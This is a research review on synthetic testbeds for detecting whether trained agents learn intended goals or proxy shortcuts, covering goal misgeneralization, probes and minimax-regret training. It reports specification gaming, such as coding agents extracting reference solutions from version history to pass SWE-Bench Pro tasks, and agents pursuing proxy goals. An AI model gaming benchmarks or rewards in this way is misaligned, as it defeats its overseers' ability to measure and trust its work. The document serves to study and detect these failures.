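# Using synthetic worlds with known rules to test whether AI agents learn the intended law or a shortcut

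## What is a synthetic world with known rules, and what is a shortcut in it?

In machine learning research, a synthetic world is an artificial game, simulation, market or language whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. A standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that acts and receives rewards) on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, and rewarded it only for touching the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour suggested that it had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

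CoinRun's *generating process* is the code that produces every observation and reward in its world. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this code controls the number and type of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles. "Get the coin" is the *intended rule*, the one the designer wants the model to learn and states before training. When the model's task is prediction, *intended law* is a more natural name. "Go right" is a *shortcut*, a different rule that fits the training cases about as well but fails on others. Because this shortcut specifies something to aim at, it is also a *proxy goal*. A level with the coin halfway along is a *disambiguating case* because the intended rule and the shortcut call for different behaviour in it. One such level can reveal more about which rule the model learned than a thousand ordinary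 levels.

Researchers described shortcuts in image classifiers before they described them in agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases such as a network that recognized cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Its toy example is a small synthetic world in which every training image shows a star or a moon. Stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. A small network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, but a designer can at least settle that by stating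 the rule in advance.

An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails *out of distribution*, on cases from a different range of situations than the training data. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built the game CoinRun to measure overfitting, so they tested their agents in distribution, on unseen levels from the same generator. They found a lot of overfitting, some of it even after training on 16,000 levels. But because the coin was also at the far right of the test levels, an agent with the go-right rule would have passed.

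### How the models learn

CoinRun agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. At each step the agent receives an observation (the pixels of the screen), and its *policy*, usually a neural network, maps that observation to an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the *reward*. An *episode* is one playthrough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses mazes in which the agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent earns +1 for reaching a particular object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach the object. The episode also ends after 200 steps. Over millions of steps, training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

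The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This fairly describes what the designer is asking for. The dispute is over whether it also describes what the trained network will do in a new maze.

With policies and rewards in hand, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the idea of a disambiguating case exact. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ when the goal is $R$, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A level fails to distinguish the intended goal $R$ from a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ if

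$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never count against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, however long the training goes on. In any other level, at least one of the policies that are perfect for the proxy incurs *regret*: it forgoes some reward compared with the best possible policy in the same level.

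Predictors take no actions. A language model learns by *next-token prediction*. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The same method works on any sequence, including the successive positions of a simulated planet. Most current models are *transformers*, networks with an "attention" mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers follow this initial *pre-training* with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on narrower data, and with reinforcement learning, in which human judgements of the model's outputs may supply the reward. A chatbot is therefore trained as a predictor and then as something like an agent, and it can go wrong in either role.

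Each training run has a *seed*, a number that fixes its random starting weights and the random order in which it takes its data. (In CoinRun, a level seed is instead the number from which the program builds a particular level.) When the data allow several rules, which one the network learns depends partly on chance, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It also depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others. The star-and-moon network could use position as a shortcut because it was fully connected; a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have done so. A result from one seed may be an accident, so Cobbe and colleagues ran their main experiment with five.

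### Capability failure, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may have suffered a *capability failure*, meaning that it has lost its competence and pursues no goal effectively. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this, and a more troubling alternative, in a single agent. It moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent does well by following it. When the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map.

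Suppose instead that the view is unchanged, but a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order replaces the expert. The agent avoids the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it follows the bot and collects repeated penalties, even though the penalties appear in its observations. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, here "follow the partner". It happened even though the reward was correct throughout training. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, since an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

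In *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, a competent agent likewise does the wrong thing, but the fault lies in the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. Langosco and colleagues point to a simple way to tell this from goal misgeneralization, which is that a gaming agent scores high on the reward its designers wrote, while a misgeneralizing agent scores low on it. A better reward would fix the Lego robot but not the CoinRun agent, which was already rewarded only for getting the coin and needed levels with the coin in other places.

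Specification gaming still occurs in current systems, at rates that vary widely with the test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited tasks that coding agents had passed in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, looking for deliberate exploits such as digging the reference solution out of a project's version history. Among the passed tasks it compared, it found exploits in 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1, and none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On another engineering benchmark, *OWE-Bench* (2026), reviewers found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. That rate counts attempts in all trials, whereas the SWE-Bench Pro audit counted only successful exploits in passed tasks. The audit also did not equalize conditions such as network access across models. The rates probably depend as much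 on the openings each benchmark leaves as on the models.

Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is competent but pursues the wrong goal, has been harder to define than to find examples of. Langosco and colleagues, who took the term from Shah and colleagues, gave the first formal definition. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did in an episode. One is that an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, and the other is that it came from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. Averaging over candidate reward functions gives the trajectory's probability under the first explanation, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and averaging over candidate devices gives its probability under the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$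 on average.

They checked this in a small grid world where they could compute both quantities. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being an agent for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

The formal definition above also does not specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes. Shah and colleagues extend the concept of goal misgeneralization to models that learned without reinforcement learning, and they add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If the coin lay on a ledge that the CoinRun agent did not know how to reach, they would class its purposeful run to the end of the level as a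 capability failure, while the formal definition could still class it as goal misgeneralization. In this literature, "pursues" describes behaviour, so their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### A wrong law and a wrong goal

A model can be wrong about how the world works without being wrong about what to pursue, and vice versa. A predictor that learns a shortcut has learned a wrong law, a rule for what follows what that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. It can't have a wrong goal, because it doesn't choose actions to bring anything about. An agent can make either error. Langosco and colleagues roughly match an agent's capabilities to an understanding of the environment's dynamics (what each action leads to) and its goals to an understanding of the reward.

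The CoinRun agent learned a usable law but the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why learning the law does not guarantee learning the right goal. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure, but their theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Suppose two goals favour exactly the same policies in every training situation but very different policies elsewhere. A training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may then produce an agent with either goal. The paper proves that this can happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

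Their example is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" score equally well in training. They give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot, and knowing more about programming doesn't help the model choose between them.

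A model can also have the right goal and the wrong law. Friedl and colleagues also imagine a weather-reporting model that receives readings from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. Suppose the model aims to report the truth but has wrongly learned that the gauge always tracks the wind. It will answer "no wind" even in a gale. So will a model that knows the gauge is jammed but aims to repeat whatever the station reports. We cannot tell from the answer alone which error produced it, and an experiment that establishes which law a model has learned does not establish its goal.

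### The families of testbed

Most of the worlds researchers have built for these questions belong to four families, which differ in what the designer knows exactly. In generated games, the designer knows how the program builds each level, what every action does and how much reward each outcome gives. In simulated physics, the designer knows the equations of motion and the *state*, the hidden variables such as mass and velocity that determine what happens next. In simulated markets, the designer sets how much buyers will pay and what sellers' costs are, and can often calculate from these the prices that competition and a cartel would produce. In toy languages, the designer writes a grammar that determines which strings are legal and, if it also assigns probabilities, how likely each next symbol is after any given beginning.

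## What can be checked when the generating process is known that natural data hide?

If two rules give the same answer in every training case, they earn the same training score, and more testing on cases of the same kind will not separate them. This identification problem is easy to see in CoinRun, because the researchers made "get the coin" and "go right" coincide. With natural data, nobody can list all the rules that fit, because even a million photographs are consistent with a huge number of labelling rules, most of which nobody has thought of.

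D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they repeated standard training procedures for images, medical scans, language and patient records with small changes, such as a new random seed. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to check one particular requirement.

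Underspecified problems, in which the intended rule and the shortcut perform equally well in training, differ from a better-known kind of failure in which the shortcut performs better. In one such failure, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations that the rest of the image might lack, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse.

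For agents, Friedl and colleagues give a formal version that they call *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let $U$ be the goal that the training reward expresses, $\tilde{U}$ some other goal, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of distributions of situations available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}],$$

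that is, if exactly the same policies are best for both. This is stricter than the condition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, which runs only from the proxy to the intended goal. The goal $\tilde{U}$ *diverges substantially* from $U$ if there is some distribution, in training or outside it, on which every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$.

Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it acts optimally for $U$ on all the training distributions but, on new distributions, acts optimally for some other goal $\tilde{U}$ and does very badly by $U$. Requiring optimal behavior in both cases rules out a mere capability failure, but it also means that an agent that occasionally falls into a pit would not strictly meet the definition.

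This can be proved in a few steps. If an agent acts optimally for $\tilde{U}$ in every possible situation, its behaviour in the ambiguous training environment is also optimal for $U$. A training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may therefore return this one, which does very badly by $U$ in a situation where the goals diverge. The premise about the training method is the weak point. Real networks have inductive biases, so training them will not produce just any optimal agent, and experiments are needed to find out which ones it does produce.

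### A maze with ten branches

Suppose a maze has ten branches and the agent may enter one of them per episode. It earns 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. In training the coin lies in branch 10, except in a share $q$ of levels, where it lies in one of the other nine. The intended rule is "enter the branch with the coin" and the shortcut is "enter branch 10". An agent that always enters branch 10 is right in a share $1-q$ of the levels and wrong in the rest, so its average reward is

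$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 0 = 1-q.$$

With $q = 0.01$, the proxy-seeking agent earns 0.99 and a perfect coin-seeker earns 1, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the share of disambiguating levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment also counts as near-optimal in training.

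A training set is also finite, and it may contain no disambiguating case at all. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn levels all have the coin in branch 10 is $(1-q)^n$. For 300 levels and $q = 0.01$,

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. In one such training set out of twenty, then, the two rules agree on every level. It takes 459 levels to bring the chance below 1%.

Now test the agents with the coin equally likely to be in any branch.

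| Agent | Average reward in training ($q = 0.01$) | Finds the coin in the test | Enters branch 10 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the coin's branch | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Always enters branch 10 | 0.99 | 10% | 100% |
| Enters a branch at random | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

If a researcher recorded only how often each agent found the coin, the second and third agents would get the same score, though one has a wrong goal and the other is incompetent. To distinguish them, the researcher also needs to record how often each agent enters branch 10.

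In CoinRun, too, an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, which can look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained such an agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

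Langosco and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

### Making cases to order

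Someone who has the program that builds the maze can choose to put the coin in branch 3. They can also vary $q$, calculate what the best possible agent would do, compare the activity inside a network with the true position of the coin, and repeat the experiment with new seeds. Knowing the rules also lets them define precisely what they are looking for. The term *world model* is vague in much of the literature, as *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) observes, but in a simulation of Newtonian physics it can be defined by a few differential equations.

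Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, such as finding the cheese from going to the corner. The share ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Under ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough for agents to pursue the intended goal. A single experiment at 5% would have given opposite results in different games, without showing how close either result was to the threshold.

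Runs can be repeated without a synthetic world, as the work of D'Amour and colleagues shows, but repeating them in a small world takes less compute. Brown and Young compared agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each in more than 250 environments outside its training distribution. They wanted to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, which is impossible to study with one agent.

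Small numbers of runs can still mislead. If the true rate of learning the shortcut were 69%, eight runs with different seeds would still all end in it about one time in twenty ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$). Eight such results are therefore good evidence that the shortcut is common under that design, but not that it is inevitable. Adding seeds doesn't help if no test level distinguishes the intended rule from the shortcut, because every run is then scored on levels where the two rules agree.

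### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts the trained model in a case where rival rules lead to different actions and records what it does. This measures what people usually care about and requires no theory of the network's internals, but the designer has to think of the rival rule first. If branch 10 is also the longest branch, a level with the coin in branch 3 can distinguish "enter the coin's branch" from "enter branch 10". Distinguishing "enter branch 10" from "enter the longest branch" requires another level, in which a different branch is the longest.

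In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, every training level ended in a wall, so the agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right". To test this, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right, which is strong evidence against "go to the wall". They acknowledge that other objectives might still explain the agent's behaviour, and claim only that a plausible proxy exists.

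A designer who knows the generating process can take any proposed rival to the intended rule, check whether the two agree on the training levels, and build a level where they differ. Knowing the process does not supply a complete list of rivals, but in a very small world the designer can test every level. If only the coin's position varies, the ten-branch maze has ten levels, so ten trials show everything a deterministic agent will do in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar for their mouse. They fixed the walls and the starting point, put the cheese in 122 places, and mapped where the mouse succeeded. The map covers one wall layout and one training seed, and the mouse might behave differently in another layout.

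The designer's imagination limits testing more with natural data than with synthetic worlds. A stress test needs an explicit requirement, and someone has to notice the ink marks before they can test whether a network depends on them. There are also theoretical limits on what anyone can infer from behaviour, whichever tests they choose. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides an agent's choices and derive bounds on how well data about its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. Friedl and colleagues add that these bounds cover only proxy goals that remain correlated with the true goal when the environment changes. The bounds therefore don't cover the agent that always enters branch 10, because its proxy goal loses that correlation.

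### Probes

As well as testing behaviour, a researcher can look for the intended law inside the network. A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a quantity, such as the coin's position, from the network's internal activity. Training a probe requires the true value of that quantity in every case, which a synthetic world provides.

A probe's score is hard to interpret by itself, because a quantity may be easy to guess without knowing the law. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a *floor*, the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from everything the network received. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

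$$U_H = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in the quantity that a prediction accounts for.

Garg tried this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same effect and the size of its sampling error. The effect's true size varies from study to study by an amount that the network is not given and must infer to weight the studies properly. A probe for the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden amount, scored 0.64 on examples like those in training and 0.40 on examples where sampling error dominated.

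The probe scored lower on the new data because they contained less information about the answer, not because the network's grasp of the problem had broken down. Garg had written the generating process and could therefore calculate the floor and ceiling of the score exactly. The ceiling had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them in the first case and 82% in the second. With natural data, a researcher can only estimate the two limits from samples or assume a perfect ceiling.

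The floor can also show that a seemingly good score means little. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. A simple linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, well above the 46% expected by chance. But Garg found that a predictor could reach 80% by knowing who had placed each disc and ignoring flips, so the probe's score was no evidence that the network kept track of them. When the probe instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, it reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The network did have the information, so a low probe score can be as misleading as a high one when the probe classifies discs by the wrong property, in this case colour instead of whether they belong to the current player.

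Even a probe score near the maximum does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, points out that a network's activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. For example, an agent that always enters branch 10 might still represent the coin's position just because the coin is on the screen. A probe would then find that position even though the agent does not use it to choose a branch.

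To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the network's activity and see whether its output changes. *MetaOthello* (2026) does this in transformers that learned more than one version of Othello's rules. The experimenters add a probe's weights to the network's activity so that a disc appears to have changed sides or vanished, then check whether the network's predictions fit the altered board. Probes trained under two versions of the rules were sometimes only moderately similar, but either one could steer the network nearly as well as the other. Comparing the probes alone would have made the two internal boards look more different than they were in use. However, an intervention strong enough to change the output may disturb more than the experimenter intended. *MetaOthello* intervened at every layer and acknowledges that this may be too much.

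### Adaptation tests

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to give it a little new training and see how it extrapolates. If it has learned where the coin is, a few examples should teach it to name the coin's branch in levels it has not seen. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inductive bias probe, which compares a model's extrapolations from small synthetic datasets with those of an *oracle*, a reference model given the true state. The result depends on which datasets and inputs the tester chooses.

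The result also depends on fine-tuning, which changes the network being tested. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to predict simulated fluids and orbits. When the network was frozen, linear probes could recover physical quantities with correlations above 0.90, even in simulations outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05, so a researcher who tested only the fine-tuned network would have concluded that it had never learned the physics.

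The opposite error occurred with a simulated supernova. The original networks had failed to learn the dynamics well, but a fully fine-tuned network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 18% (with an uncertainty as large as the figure itself). Fine-tuning had apparently taught the network what the test was meant to detect. Internò and colleagues conclude that researchers should leave the network frozen and use simple probes. That avoids this error but brings back another, because probing a frozen network does not show whether the network would use the information in a new task. When the two methods give different results, both may be correct, because a model may contain the information without relying on it when it learns something new.

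### Comparison with an optimal policy

A designer who knows the rules can also calculate the best possible policy and use it as an oracle to measure exactly how far an agent falls short (its regret). In simulated markets, the designer can sometimes calculate a trader's exact best response to the other traders. In natural settings the best achievable result is usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate it, for example from the best result so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared such an estimate with the exact value from a graph algorithm. The estimate worked poorly in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, because agents rarely did well by chance in the disambiguating levels. If no run has done well in a level, the estimated best result is too low, and a bad run seems to have little regret.

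Knowing the optimal behavior still doesn't explain why an agent falls short of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model on reaching a goal in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some like mazes, and compares its moves with the shortest paths found by the A\* algorithm. When the model leaves the shortest path, it may be pursuing a different goal or may have misread the map.

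The ten-branch maze shows how to tell these apart. Take an agent that is after the coin but clumsy. It enters the coin's branch 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. In the uniform test its average regret is 0.6, against 0.9 for the agent that always enters branch 10. Both numbers are bad, and neither says anything about goals. But the clumsy agent enters branch 10 in only

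$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{0.6}{9} = 0.1$$

of the levels, the same as a perfect coin-seeker. Its mistakes are scattered, while the other agent's all lead to the same place.

When the possible wrong goals are less obvious, a researcher can judge the agent against what it is able to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent on a scale where 0 is a random policy's performance and 1 is the best performance that the agent's measured capabilities allow. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has. A score above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated the agent's capabilities. If they overestimate them, the score is too low, and an agent doing its best looks as if it isn't trying.

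## Do agents trained in generated games learn the intended goal or a proxy?

Langosco and colleagues made four tasks from three games in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. They designed each task's training levels so that pursuing a proxy goal earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, or nearly as much. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and then tested it on altered levels without further training.

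| Task | The agent earns reward for | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere reachable | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with two cues | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually goes to the gem |
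| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. The training levels in CoinRun and the cheese maze were ambiguous, as Friedl and colleagues define the term.

In the maze with two cues, the line appeared in random places, so the agent could not use position as a shortcut. It chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials (excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer meant "lines" or "yellow things", and the reward was consistent with both. The experiment is better evidence that the network's inductive bias favoured colour over shape than that the agent failed to learn the intended goal.

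Keys and chests is the only one of the four in which the proxy was imperfect during training. Picking up a key gave no reward in itself, but keys were scarce, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests.

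### How many levels with the coin elsewhere are enough?

Langosco and colleagues tested how stable the CoinRun result was by training a series of agents and varying the share of training levels, from 0 to 20%, in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured goal misgeneralization on the test levels and capability failures on levels like the training levels.

A share of 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The experiment was first published in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), where the commenter adamShimi read the graph as showing that a 2% share cut the failures to a third. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more common as the share rose. One guess was that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but did not yet have the skill to do anything more complicated.

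Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000, but an agent that always runs right would still reach the coin in some of them. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained bumped into a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. If that figure carries over, a right-running agent would have missed the coin in only about 800 of the 2,000 levels, or less than 1% of its training levels.

The experiment also needs a control because agents sometimes reach the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that could not see the coin and found a slight attraction to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible, their agent's reward, averaged over ten seeds, hardly changed. The results differ a little, perhaps because of the training or the way each team set up its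 control, but in both experiments the agents were at most weakly attracted to the coin.

Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents went on to find coins anywhere. The cheese maze needed much more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese vary within a region around the top right corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that the amount of variety that worked in one game will work in another. Brown and Young compared more than 100 training pipelines to find out what such differences depend on.

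### Shields without monsters and a guide who lies

The researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, but in a grid game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, the agent ends up out of distribution without anyone changing the game. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

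Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes, then ran both for 200 steps and averaged the results over 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well as one that prefers them only when they are useful. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed every monster. The 25-step agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than the 200-step agent. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

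The agent's own success in removing the monsters created the new situation, and a test no longer than the training episodes would have missed the problem. The reward was informative throughout, since the agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields. A preference for shields survived because it rarely reduced the reward in the first 25 steps. The agent trained on 25-step episodes still ate some apples after the monsters had gone, so its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and the intended policy.

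The agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres differs from the CoinRun agent in that nobody set out to make it fail. It came from a project on cultural transmission, meaning learning by watching others. During training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order of spheres it had been shown. In the test with a misleading bot, or "anti-expert", the bot stayed throughout, and the agent scored far worse than a random policy.

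A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no signal that it has made a mistake. The sphere agent could see its penalties, so in principle it could have started exploring. It was never rewarded for following the partner, but it was also trained to predict the partner's location, which may have made the partner unusually prominent in what the network learned. The original project suggested fixing this by training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

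This case weakens the complaint that goal misgeneralization appears only in games designed to produce it, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

### Learning more than one reward

If the training levels allow two goals, one option is to have the agent work out both and ask which was meant. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving the images from its first 50 steps in each. By comparing the new images with the old ones, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one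 corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

If nobody is available to say which of the two candidate rewards is intended, the agent can maximize their average. This "prudent" version got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels. In the other version, a person would choose the intended reward by comparing two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward, using its own estimate of that reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also turned back for coins it had passed, which the standard agent did not do. A program that only moved right got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

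The ACE agent did better than the standard agent, but it had the advantage of having seen levels like those in the test beforehand and, in the better version, having practised on them. The experiment covers a single game with one well-known proxy, and ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it would work with a dozen plausible goals instead of two. Armstrong and colleagues also did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the test levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 28% of coins a better agent could have reached.

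### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how often the agent trains on each level. Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. They compare this with *minimax expected regret*, which chooses the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary picks the levels.

Their result about averages assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of disambiguating levels in training and $\beta$ the share after deployment. In each disambiguating level, at least one policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short by more than some amount $C$ on the intended goal. We can therefore build a policy that is perfect for the proxy in every level but falls short by more than $C$ on the intended goal in every disambiguating level.

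In all the other levels, whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. In a disambiguating level it can lose at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$. Training is imperfect, so suppose it may return any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may return this policy, which loses more than $\beta C$ on average after deployment.

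The theorem shows only that this can happen. It assumes nothing about inductive bias, and in CoinRun, 2% of levels was enough to prevent most of the failures.

For the minimax objective, write $G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average regret of policy $\pi$ under the intended goal $R$ when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Then

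$$G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon .$$

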